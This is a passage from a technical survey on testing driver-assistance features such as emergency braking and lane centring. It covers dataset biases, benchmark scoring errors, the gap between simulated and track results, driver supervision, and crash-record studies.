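No common measure of eventful driving exists, so the last column gives only a rough idea. None of these collections is designed to contain many crashes. For lane centring on motorways, comma2k19 is closer to the real task than the city datasets, but it covers a single stretch of road. Waymo's dataset is the best of these for finding weaknesses, but for the same reason an average score on it does not show how a system performs in ordinary driving.

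The best-known warning about datasets is a 2023 result on nuScenes. Zhai and colleagues tested AD-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras or lidar, only the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn left". Its planned path was on average about 20% closer to the human driver's than the paths of systems that used cameras, although those systems had fewer predicted collisions.

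AD-MLP scored well because recent motion nearly determines the next three seconds of most nuScenes driving. If a driver slows at 0.3 m/s², a prediction of constant speed is only 1.35 metres wrong after three seconds, and a network given the acceleration does better still. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² because a van has pulled out, the same prediction is 18 metres wrong, and the braking could not have been predicted from the car's earlier motion. A braking function has to work in such moments, but they are too rare to affect the average error much.

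For example, suppose a camera-based system has an error of 0.3 metres in steady driving and 0.5 metres in eventful scenes, while a blind system has errors of 0.25 and 3 metres. If 1% of the scenes are eventful, the blind system has the lower average error, 0.28 metres against 0.30. If 10% are eventful, its average error is clearly higher, 0.53 metres against 0.32.

Real results follow this pattern. On the recordings that come with Bench2Drive, which Jia and colleagues built around difficult situations, the blind network AD-MLP had an average error of 3.64 metres, compared with 0.73 for UniAD. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed. On the remaining scenes, a similar blind network scored 65.6 and a system with cameras and lidar scored 84.0.

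*DriveE2E* tried to make the material more varied by filming traffic with cameras on poles, which record vehicles that a lorry would hide from a car's own sensors. Its developers rebuilt the 15 intersections in CARLA, matched the weather and light of each clip, and gave the simulated car a sensor layout like that of nuScenes. They tested five models on this material, including AD-MLP, UniAD and VAD, and the one with the largest replay error also drove worst. However, they scored each recorded path partly on whether it obeyed the traffic rules and discarded scenes with low scores. This gives clean training examples, but it probably removes some of the drivers that emergency braking is meant to deal with.

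Scores for openpilot-style models also depend on which dataset or simulator is used. In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), Chen and colleagues rebuilt the driving network with public data because comma does not publish its training data. They tested it on nuScenes, comma2k19, CARLA and their own recordings, and judged it on par with the original. In the comparison by Gao, Liu and colleagues, the unmodified openpilot model came last on NAVSIM but not in AlpaSim.

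The gap is wider when the test is outside the product's purpose. Fu and colleagues compared openpilot with Apollo and Autoware.Auto at a simulated city junction. Openpilot missed 17 of the 23 objects missed in their simulations, even though they counted only objects in the car's path and within the camera's view. But they list openpilot as a motorway system, and it ran without the radar that many of its supported cars use. The result is a reason not to let the software drive through city junctions on its own, which its developers leave to the driver anyway, but it doesn't show how well openpilot detects a slower car on a motorway.

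### How a scoring rule can distort a result

Even when the simulator and routes are the same, a score can measure something other than what its name suggests. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines Bench2Drive, the benchmark whose driving scores the Bosch team compared with NAVSIM's. Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving.

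The scoring program has several errors. It treats data recorded 20 times a second as if it were recorded 10 times a second, which doubles every jerk value. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates appear about 57 times too large. As a result, almost any movement counts as uncomfortable, and a stationary car always passes.

Across eight driving models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. The two models with the highest comfort scores, VAD and UniAD, stood still for 48% and 46% of the time and had the lowest driving scores. Correcting the errors lowered the correlation to 0.66. It fell to 0.06 only when the researchers scored comfort per stretch of road, so that a stopped car gets no points.

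Bench2Drive's efficiency score, which compares the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic, served as a check on the corrected comfort score, since faster driving should usually be a little less comfortable. The correlation between efficiency and comfort was −0.41 with the original comfort score, which could easily be chance, and −0.69 with the corrected score, which is borderline statistically significant for eight models. The correction also removes an apparent strong trade-off between comfort and good driving, which arose because models with low driving scores seemed comfortable when they were stuck.

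A more serious problem for driver assistance is that Bench2Drive's standard controller can override the model's steering. Many models output a planned path, which the controller turns into steering commands, but it steers towards the next point on the route instead whenever this requires a smaller steering angle or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios it overrode the model in more than half of all frames. This hides whether the software corrects its own drift, which a closed-loop test of lane centring should reveal.

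The researchers switched this off and reran ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. Small changes mean little over only ten routes, because CARLA's results vary from run to run, but UniAD's drop is much harder to attribute to chance. Only these two of the eight models in the study use the standard controller, so the fault does not affect every published Bench2Drive score.

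The team also ran a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.57 under the standard rules, within five points of both UniAD and VAD. Like AD-MLP on nuScenes, this baseline takes almost no compute to run. If such a baseline scores nearly as well as the system under test, engineers should look for harder scenes or a better scoring rule before they trust the comparison.

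## Whether simulated results hold on the track and the road

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and that of the matching real test. It can affect anything the simulation imitates, such as the camera image, tyre grip or the software's reaction time. In a pass/fail test, the gap matters when it changes the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the reverse happens.

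A false activation is a wrong action by the car, unlike a false alarm, which is a wrong test result. A simulator that leaves out radar reflections gives false confidence about false activations, because the simulated car won't brake for a metal bridge as the real one does.

False confidence is usually the worse error, since it can let a dangerous fault reach customers. A false alarm mostly wastes time, but it can also do harm if engineers change a braking function that was working, for example by making it so sensitive that it brakes needlessly. Sorokin and colleagues make a similar judgement. Their search combines a fast simulator with a detailed one, and uses the detailed one in doubtful cases to avoid missing failures that only it reveals.

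### Why one agreement figure misleads

Suppose a manufacturer runs an emergency-braking function through the same 1,000 scenarios in simulation and on a track. The function fails 50 scenarios on the track. In simulation, it fails 40 of those 50, plus 30 that it passed on the track.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 920 | 930 |
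| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The simulation and track results agreed in 960 of 1,000 scenarios, or 96%. Yet the simulation missed a fifth of the failures seen on the track, and 43% of the failures it predicted did not occur there. The agreement is high mainly because most of the scenarios are easy. A simulator that passed every run would agree with the track 95% of the time.

The agreement figure also depends on which scenarios the engineers choose. If they had chosen a harder set in which 500 of the 1,000 fail on the track, and the simulator made both kinds of error at the same rates as before, agreement would drop to 88% and the share of alarms that are false would drop from 43% to 4%. Two teams could therefore report very different figures for the same simulator.

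Engineers often take simulated failures to the track to confirm them. This measures false alarms, where the function fails in simulation but passes on the track. It doesn't measure false confidence, where the function passes in simulation but fails on the track. To measure that, engineers also have to test simulated passes on the track, which can seem wasteful. If 300 scenarios drawn at random from the simulated passes all pass on the track, the share of wrong passes is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

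### How a small error flips a verdict

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) detects a pedestrian 15.5 metres ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². Its braking distance is v²/2a = 12.1 metres. If the software and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 2.8 metres before braking, so it stops after 14.8 metres, about 70 centimetres short of the pedestrian.

A car travelling at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs 16.2 metres to stop. If a person is 15.5 metres ahead when the delay begins, only 11.33 metres remain when the car starts to slow down, so it hits her at √(13.89² − 2 × 8 × 11.33) = 3.4 m/s, or about 12 km/h. A simulator that assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds would report a pass, because the car would then stop in 14.8 metres. Other small errors can have the same effect.

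| What the simulator gets wrong | Value in the simulator | Value in the real car | What the real car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response delay | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | Hits her at 12 km/h |
| Braking on dry tarmac | 8 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² | Hits her at 5 km/h |
| Detection, one image late at 20 images a second | 15.5 m | 14.8 m | Hits her at 2 km/h |
| Road surface | 8 m/s² (dry) | 4 m/s² (slippery) | Hits her at 34 km/h |

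At 50 km/h, an extra 0.1 seconds before braking moves the stopping point by 1.4 metres, wherever the car detects the pedestrian. This delay changes a pass to a fail only if the simulated car stopped with less than 1.4 metres to spare. If the detection distances in a test set were spread evenly between 10 and 40 metres, this would happen in about one scenario in 20, and simulation and track would still agree 95% of the time. A search program that looks for near misses concentrates on these scenarios, so the same error would make a much larger share of its results wrong. Reporting the distance left as well as the pass or fail result would help engineers decide which simulated passes to check on the track.

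### Repeating simulated tests with real vehicles

Few published experiments compare simulated results with tests of a full-size car. One of the clearest, though now old, is described in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The team tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's automated driving system from January 2019. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before stopping and how long she hesitated.

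Researchers ran 1,294 random combinations of test settings in a simulated copy of the GoMentum Station test ground in California. About 2% of the runs were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers then repeated seven of the runs on the real test ground, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
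|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar cases were unsafe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar cases were safe too | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since only about one in 50 randomly drawn cases would have failed in simulation. But there were too few track runs to estimate rates reliably. Five unsafe runs in eight are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and one in 15 with a share of up to 32%. Repeated runs of one case are also not fully independent evidence.

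In the only case of false confidence, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, almost the same as in one of the safest cases (5.95 metres), but one of three track runs came within 1.94 metres. The simulated distance did not indicate this risk, but the team had already marked the case as marginal because of the results in neighbouring cases. Engineers may therefore learn more from checking whether a small change in the scenario would produce a failure than from the distance in a single run.

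The track results varied as well. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. One of the two cases that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs and safe in the other two. If a real test fails half the time, even a perfect simulator cannot correctly predict the result of a single run more than half the time, so track runs need repeating, as flaky simulations do.

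Some of the disagreement came from the experiment rather than the simulator. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so an operator started it by hand after a countdown. GPS errors could shift the car's starting point, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. At that rate, the 300 runs needed to limit false confidence to 1% would take twelve half-days, even without setting up new scenarios.

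Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs of the six unsafe track runs. In one run, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In four others, it had switched back and forth between yielding and passing in front of her, and in the last it had wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. They diagnosed only the track runs, so simulated runs that were also unsafe may have failed for different reasons, and a fix that works in the simulator might not work in the car.

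#### Lane keeping on a model car

Lane keeping is cheaper to test at a small scale. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale model car that drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre indoor track. They rebuilt the room in a simulator and matched the virtual camera to the real one in height, field of view and frame rate. They trained three lane-keeping networks, each once on simulated drives and once on real ones. All six trained models completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

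To provoke failures, they disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, including noise, blur, fog and brightness changes, each at five strengths. Every network drove one lap under each condition in the simulator and one on the real track, which gave 285 pairs of laps. The published counts are enough to reconstruct the table of verdicts, but the numbers are approximate because two of the paper's tables differ by a run or two.

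| | Left the real track | Stayed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the simulated track | 181 | 18 |
| Stayed on the simulated track | 25 | 61 |

The simulated and real verdicts agreed in 85% of the pairs, but the real car failed 29% of the laps that the simulated car passed. The disturbances were so severe that the real car failed 72% of its laps, so a simulator that predicted failure on every lap would have agreed with it that often. Stocco and colleagues also scored how badly each lap went, based on how early the car left the track and whether it got back. By this stricter measure, the simulated and real results matched in 58% of the pairs, the real car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%.

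Most of the false confidence came from blurred images and images with altered brightness or contrast. With altered brightness or contrast, the networks passed 18 of 45 laps in simulation but only seven on the real track. With blurred images, they passed 21 of 75 laps in simulation and 13 on the real track. With pixelated or compressed images, they did slightly better on the real track, passing 35 laps compared with 30 in simulation. Lighting in the real room already varies, unlike simulated lighting, which may be why the networks coped worse there with further changes.

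Deliberate attacks had the opposite result. The team added a computed pattern to every image to push the steering to one side. In 36 pairs, the real car never did worse than the simulated one, and in 16 it did better. One network steered the car off the simulated track in eight of 12 attacks and off the real track in none. Stocco and colleagues suspect that noise in real images disrupts the pattern. Testers who relied on simulation would have overestimated the danger from attacks and underestimated the danger from poor lighting.

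The experiment has two weaknesses apart from the small car. The networks in each pair had the same design but different training data, so some of the gap comes from the networks and not the test environments. Each condition also had only one lap in each environment, so chance variation between laps counts as disagreement.

The team also tried using the simulator to choose which tests to run on the real track. They measured how uncertain each network was in the 86 laps that it passed in simulation, and picked the 42 most uncertain. These included 21 of the 25 laps that failed on the track. This is a promising way to choose track tests because it directly targets simulated passes that may be misleading. However, they set the cutoff using the same laps on which they tested it, so the method needs checking on new data.

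### When the motion matches but the verdict may not

Carmakers often compare curves of speed, distance and acceleration instead of verdicts. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, did this for a simulator that Volvo Cars uses to develop its automated driving functions. At the AstaZero test track, the real car drove towards a dummy car that stood still, cut in ahead or appeared when another vehicle moved out of the way. The researchers planned five runs of each scenario but used four for the last scenario.

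They measured the similarity of the curves by Pearson correlation and by relative error:

relative error = √(mean of (m − g)²) / √(mean of m²)

Here m is the track measurement and g is the simulated value at the same moment. Most correlations exceeded 0.9, but the relative errors varied much more.

| Scenario | Distance to the other vehicle | Speed | Acceleration along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
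| Stationary target, approach at 70 km/h | 5–17% | 4–5% | 15–19% |
| Cut-in, at 30 km/h | 13–17% | 2–3% | 21–23% |
| Stationary target revealed on a bend, at 55 km/h | 8–44% | 4–9% | 21–37% |

Speed matches better than acceleration partly because speed is acceleration added up over time, so brief errors cancel. The worst errors come from two runs on the bend that, according to Fei and colleagues, went poorly on the track.

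A high correlation is weak evidence that simulated braking matches real braking, because it ignores any constant factor between the curves. If a real car always braked at 80% of the simulated rate, the correlation would be 1. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6.4 m/s² instead of the simulated 8 m/s² needs 3 metres more to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian in the earlier example. The relative error would be 25%, which Fei and colleagues class as "fair".

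Their simulator also had ideal sensors. The team adjusted its detection range and the car's starting speed to match the track runs, so that both cars would begin to react under the same conditions. This is sensible for testing planning, control and vehicle motion. But it makes the real car's detection distance an input to the simulation, and in the pedestrian example a 70-centimetre error in that distance was enough to cause a collision. The study reports no pass/fail comparison, so it cannot show how often a car would pass in simulation but fail on the track.

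Stocco and colleagues show that a simulator's apparent accuracy depends on which signal is compared. In undisturbed driving, the steering commands in simulation and in the real world were statistically indistinguishable, so comparing only those commands would have suggested that the simulator was accurate. But the car's position in the lane differed for all three networks, and the real car followed a less smooth path with more frequent corrections.

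Repeating a simulation does not remove the differences between simulated and real runs. Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position data, fed the measured timings back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They compared the paths with a measure that equals 1 if two paths are a metre apart throughout. The simulated runs differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 on average, but from the real run by 0.9 to 1.4. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

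### Which discrepancies matter for which feature

The same modelling error can decide one feature's test and hardly affect another's.

| What the simulator may get wrong | Emergency braking | Adaptive cruise control | Lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Late detection leaves too little room to stop | Late reaction to a car that cuts in | Worn or wet lane markings go undetected |
| Radar reflections | A bridge or sign causes a false activation | The car follows the wrong vehicle or brakes for none | Usually no effect |
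| Tyres and brakes | Determine where the car stops | Little effect while braking is gentle | Little effect, except in sharp bends and on slippery roads |
| Delay | Moves the stopping point by speed × delay | Costs a small part of a long gap | Leaves the car off course and can make it weave |

Emergency braking is sensitive to all four because it uses most of the available grip at the last moment. Cruise control is less sensitive to delay and tyre grip. If a car follows another at 25 m/s with a gap of 37.5 metres and closes on it at 4 m/s, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds shortens the gap by 0.4 metres, or about 1%. Tyre grip hardly matters either, because the car brakes at perhaps 2 m/s² on a road that allows 8. A simulator with ideal sensors and rough tyre physics may therefore be good enough for testing how cruise control keeps its distance, but it cannot test whether the radar picks the right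 vehicle to follow.

For lane centring, delay matters most where the road changes direction. A car that enters a bend with a 500-metre radius at 25 m/s and steers 0.1 seconds late will be heading 0.29° off course and drift outwards at 12.5 centimetres per second until it corrects. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it drifts at 37.5 centimetres per second, and the stronger correction can carry it past the centre of the lane.

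Lane centring also depends on how the lane markings look. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper about lane-keeping assistance in production cars, cites track and road studies in which lane detection varied with rainfall, the contrast of the markings and how strongly they reflect headlights back to the car. A simulator that draws every line in clean, uniform white will make lane centring seem more reliable on rainy nights than it is, however accurate its steering model.

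Delays are hard to predict before the software runs on the car's own computer, because fitting a network to that hardware changes how long the network takes to produce a result, as an interviewee told Song and colleagues. Testers can measure the delay on that hardware and put it into the simulator. Since the delay varies with the computer's load, they need the longest delays as well as the average.

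Simulation errors can also cancel out in one test but not in the next. Suppose a real car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², while the simulator assumes 0.2 seconds and 7.17 m/s².

| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | 6.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 16.2 m |
| 100 km/h | 56.6 m | 59.3 m |

A comparison at 50 km/h alone would show perfect agreement, but the simulator would make the system look safer than it is at lower speeds and less safe than it is at higher speeds. Engineers avoid this error by measuring delay and braking separately or by comparing stopping distances at several speeds.

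Another way to separate the causes is to replace simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared two driving systems on a small car with a camera and lidar, and on its digital copy. The four arrangements were pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, mixed reality and fully real driving. The paper assessed actuation, perception and driving behaviour separately. A failure that first appears once the real car is moving suggests a problem with the vehicle model, and one that appears only with real sensors suggests a problem with perception. The car drove indoors, so the size of the gaps would not apply to a full-size car on a wet road, but carmakers could use the same sequence with their own vehicles.

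### What researchers measure and what they leave out

In an October 2026 mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues show how rarely researchers test whether a modelling error leads to a wrong verdict. They found that 179 studies (76%) propose ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, while 56 only measure it. They sort the measurements into four families, which cover sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and three report all four. A study that makes simulated images more realistic but measures only the images cannot show whether the car would drive differently.

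Few of the studies test a named driver-assistance function. Eleven test lane keeping or lane changing, ten test adaptive cruise control and six test emergency braking. Only eight report a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Camera perception is tested in 56 studies and radar in ten, although many cars use radar for emergency braking and cruise control. Of the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, two model computing delays and another six connect a real control unit. The researchers published no code, data or other materials for 188 studies (80%), so outsiders cannot recalculate the results.

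The mapping probably undercounts studies of driver assistance. The database search included "adaptive cruise control" and general terms such as "ADAS", but not emergency braking or lane keeping by name, and the team excluded industrial reports. Carmakers may have large sets of paired tests that they do not publish. Even so, there is little public evidence on whether simulated emergency-braking results hold on the road.

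Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated and real runs and report all four cells of the pass/fail table. They also want separate disagreement rates for routine scenarios and for those close to the limit. If 100 of the 1,000 scenarios in the example were close to the limit and accounted for 35 of the 40 disagreements, agreement would be 99.4% for routine scenarios but only 65% near the limit, where engineers most need the simulator to be right.

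Both runs in a pair also need the same software, scenario and rule for deciding what counts as a failure. Fremont and colleagues, for example, measured distance from the centre of the car, 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. If one team measured from the centre and another from the bumper, they could disagree about whether identical runs were failures.

Paired runs can also correct a simulator's estimates without making the simulator more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to *Sim2Val*, the comparison of simulated and real drives mentioned earlier, which uses a statistical method called control variates. Engineers run a random sample of scenarios both on the track and in simulation, and a much larger number in simulation alone. The corrected failure rate is

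track failure rate − β × (simulated failure rate in the sample − simulated failure rate overall)

where β measures how strongly track failures go along with simulated ones.

In the 1,000-scenario example, β is 0.56 and the simulated failure rate is 7%. Suppose the engineers repeat 100 of the scenarios on the track and three fail, while four of the same 100 fail in simulation. About seven simulated failures would be typical, so the sample was evidently easier than average. The correction raises the estimated track failure rate from 3% to 3 + 0.56 × (7 − 4) = 4.7%, close to the true 5%.

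The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of verdicts, because the method can reduce the variance of the estimate to as little as 1 − ρ² of its original value. Here ρ is 0.66, so 100 paired track tests provide about as much information as 176 track tests alone. This gain is useful but far from enough to replace track testing. With a correlation of 0.95, the same 100 tests would provide as much information as about 1,000 track tests alone.

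Such corrections apply only to the kind of scenarios the engineers sampled, and only while the relation between simulator and car stays the same. Retraining the driving software, changing a sensor or updating the simulator can alter that relation. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend working out which earlier comparisons each change affects and repeating those. Nobody yet knows how reliably engineers can identify the affected comparisons. The researchers suggest testing this by making controlled changes, repeating both the selected comparisons and the full set, and counting the wrong verdicts that the selected comparisons miss.

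## The supervising driver and the evidence from cars in use

Paired runs in a simulator and on a track test the car. On the road, a driver-assistance system also relies on the driver to watch and correct it, so its safety depends on how often the software makes a mistake and how often the driver fails to catch it.

Suppose a lane-centring function needs a correction from the driver once every 100 km, and drivers miss one correction in 10,000. The car then leaves its lane once every million kilometres. A new version needs a correction only once every 1,000 km, but its drivers get used to rarely having to act and miss one in 500. The car now leaves its lane once every 500,000 km, twice as often as before, although the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. A test of the software alone would wrongly rank the new version as safer.

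Replay cannot measure the driver's contribution, because the person in the recording was supervising different software or driving unaided. Shadow mode cannot measure it either, because the driver does not experience the new software. Software simulation usually leaves out the driver, as in the openpilot study by Norden and colleagues, or uses a simulated driver who brakes after a fixed reaction time.

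A simulation that gives every driver the same reaction time misses the most dangerous cases. Suppose a car at 110 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle that comes into view 150 metres ahead, and the car's systems do not respond. A simulated driver who brakes at 7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds stops with 37 metres to spare. A driver who is reading a message, looks up three seconds late and then takes the same 1.5 seconds to react has 12.5 metres left for braking and hits the vehicle at 99 km/h. If one driver in 50 looks up that late, the average reaction time rises by only 0.06 seconds, so a simulation that uses the average would show every car stopping in time.

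### What drivers keep out of the recordings

Drivers also influence what the recordings contain. To compare steering programs without driving a car each time, comma's engineers trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict how a car moves sideways. The inputs include the car's speed, its forward acceleration, the sideways tilt of the road and the steering command. In simulation, the network replaces the car and uses its own earlier predictions as input. comma used it to compare three ways of calculating the steering command for a Chevrolet model. The method that did best in simulation also did better than the released one on the road.

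The simulator reproduces rapid weaving badly because users usually switch openpilot off when the car starts to weave, so the recordings contain hardly any of it. A steering program that makes a real car weave could therefore pass the simulated test. More recordings from customers would not solve this, because other customers would switch the system off too. Someone has to record the weaving on a test track by deliberately leaving the system on.

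Each take-over also leaves no record of what the software would have done next. If a log shows the car 30 centimetres from the lane line when the driver steers back, nobody knows whether the software would have corrected the car's position. Drivers also take over for harmless reasons, such as leaving the motorway. Goff and colleagues expected users to switch a Level 2 system off regularly, so they measured how much people used openpilot instead of counting take-overs.

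Recordings of drivers raise a similar problem. To train its distraction-detection network to work with more kinds of people and car interiors, comma collected video of more than 3,200 users, four times as many as before. Users choose whether to share this video, and those who often text while driving may be less willing to.

Drivers also choose where to use a feature, which distorts comparisons of crash rates. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million kilometres on motorways and two in towns, whether the feature is on or off. If 90% of the distance with the feature on is on motorways, but only 20% of the distance with it off, the overall rates are 0.65 crashes per million kilometres with it on and 1.7 with it off. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that the feature prevents 62% of crashes.

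### Simulators with a person at the wheel

In a driver-in-the-loop simulator, a person sits in a real cabin and drives through a computer-generated world. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes such tests at General Motors. Hundreds of volunteers have driven in a Cadillac Lyriq or another GM model inside a 360-degree simulated scene. Engineers record where the drivers look and for how long, their heart rate and sweating, and how many seconds they need to take full control. To distract the drivers, GM has them play Candy Crush on a phone, then interrupts them. Afterwards it asks whether they understood and trusted the system.

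GM wants to know whether its alerts come early enough and whether drivers take over when the car is driving well. The tests are partly to prepare for a version of its Super Cruise system, planned for 2028, that would let drivers look away from the road. That version would be an automated driving system, and drivers would be allowed to play a game. With today's Super Cruise, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road, so playing the same game in a test simulates misuse. The article gives no take-over times.

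Volunteers in a simulator know they are being tested and that something will probably happen, whereas a commuter whose car has steered faultlessly for six months does not expect anything to go wrong. Simulator tests can therefore measure how quickly a distracted driver recovers, but they are a poor way to find out how often drivers let themselves be distracted, and the risk depends on both.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a study led from TU Wien in Austria, examined whether a system feels the same in a simulator as in a car. In both settings, 22 professional drivers rated two steering functions: one that steers the car back only when it gets close to a lane line, and lane centring, which steers continuously. They drove a real car on a proving ground first, then a simulator with a moving platform, a 250-degree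 view and the car's original steering system. The simulator ran the same lane-function code as the car.

On a straight road, the drivers let the car drift and changed lanes at 90 km/h, and let lane centring steer at 100 km/h. After five repetitions, they rated interaction, perceived safety and performance, as well as more detailed properties. None of the three main ratings differed significantly between the car and the simulator for either function.

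Three detailed ratings did differ. The drivers found the lane-departure function weaker and easier to override in the simulator than in the real car, and lane centring more consistent. Six of the seven comments about the real car's consistency mentioned that lane centring acted differently on the left and right sides of the lane. Wei and colleagues suspect that this was caused by the sideways slope of the real road, which their simulated road lacked. A team that tuned lane centring only in this simulator might not notice that it pulls to one side on sloping roads.

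The drivers also tended to feel less sideways jerk in the simulator. Its moving platform had little room to travel, so it reproduced only 75% of the sideways acceleration and filtered out the slow changes. Drivers' ratings of lane-centring performance were closely related to jerk, so a simulator that reduces jerk could make an abrupt function seem acceptable.

Wei and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the main ratings are valid in absolute terms, meaning that they match those from the real car. With 22 drivers and a significance threshold of 0.1, a difference needed an effect size of about 0.35 to count as significant. They call 0.3 a medium effect, so the study could easily miss a medium difference. The difference in the performance rating for lane centring, with an effect size of 0.32, fell below the threshold. All the drivers tried the real car first, and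 their memory of it may have influenced their ratings of the simulator. The result supports using such a simulator for early tuning on straight roads, but it is not evidence about how ordinary people supervise the system, because the drivers were attentive professionals.

### What crash records show about emergency braking

The largest body of evidence on ordinary drivers comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) combines equipment records for 98 million cars of model years 2015–2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

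The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled. As a substitute, they counted crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which should depend on how much a car is on the road and not on whether it has emergency braking. The estimated reduction in crashes is

1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

where S is the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead, C the number hit from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the feature. If cars without emergency braking hit 1,000 vehicles for every 1,000 times that they are hit, and cars with it hit 510, the reduction is 49%. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

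| Feature | Crashes counted | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Car hits the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance | Car leaves the road, no other vehicle involved | 5.3% | 9.2% | Not significant |
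| The same plus lane centring | Car leaves the road, no other vehicle involved | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

The 49.1% estimate has a 95% interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. The estimate for pedestrian braking is much less certain, with an interval of 3.6% to 13.2%, and covers only crashes with at least a possible injury. The lane figures are also hard to interpret, because PARTS had data on which features a car had but not on whether they were switched on, and drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features. A 4% reduction could mean that the feature does little, or that it works well but few people use it.

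Other studies agree about emergency braking but differ about lane keeping. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that injury crashes in GM cars fell by 57% with emergency braking and 14% with lane-keeping assistance. NHTSA estimated that lane-keeping assistance made fatal road departures 24% less likely, but the interval was 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be close to the PARTS figures.

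Using rear hits as a stand-in for distance could overstate the benefit of emergency braking. If the system makes cars stop abruptly, other vehicles may hit them from behind more often, and the formula would count that harm as a benefit. A 2% rise in such hits would turn a true reduction of 48.1% into an apparent 49.1%. A comparison with actual mileage suggests that the effect is small. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a study using vehicle mileage and telematics data found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% by the crash-based method. A large rise in rear hits would have made the crash-based figure higher than the mileage-based one.

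Mileage data does not correct for differences between buyers. If people who choose cars with emergency braking would have hit 10% fewer vehicles anyway, a true reduction of 43% would appear as 49%. Adjusting for age and type of car helps, but police reports do not record how carefully someone usually drives. Even so, only a very large difference between buyers could explain a halving of crashes by itself.

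The comparison group is also disappearing. According to PARTS's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), the share of cars with forward collision warning rose from 12.8% in model year 2015 to 94% in 2023. So few recent cars lack the feature that the analysts had to correct for the fact that newer cars tend to crash less. Future analyses will mostly be limited to comparing one generation of emergency braking with another. The analysts have already found that the crash reduction rose from 45.5% for the 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

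The injury study came out in November 2025, more than two years after the crash records end in September 2023. The study does not separate software versions, or distinguish systems that use only a camera from those that also use radar. An engineer therefore cannot use crash statistics to find out whether last month's update improved braking.

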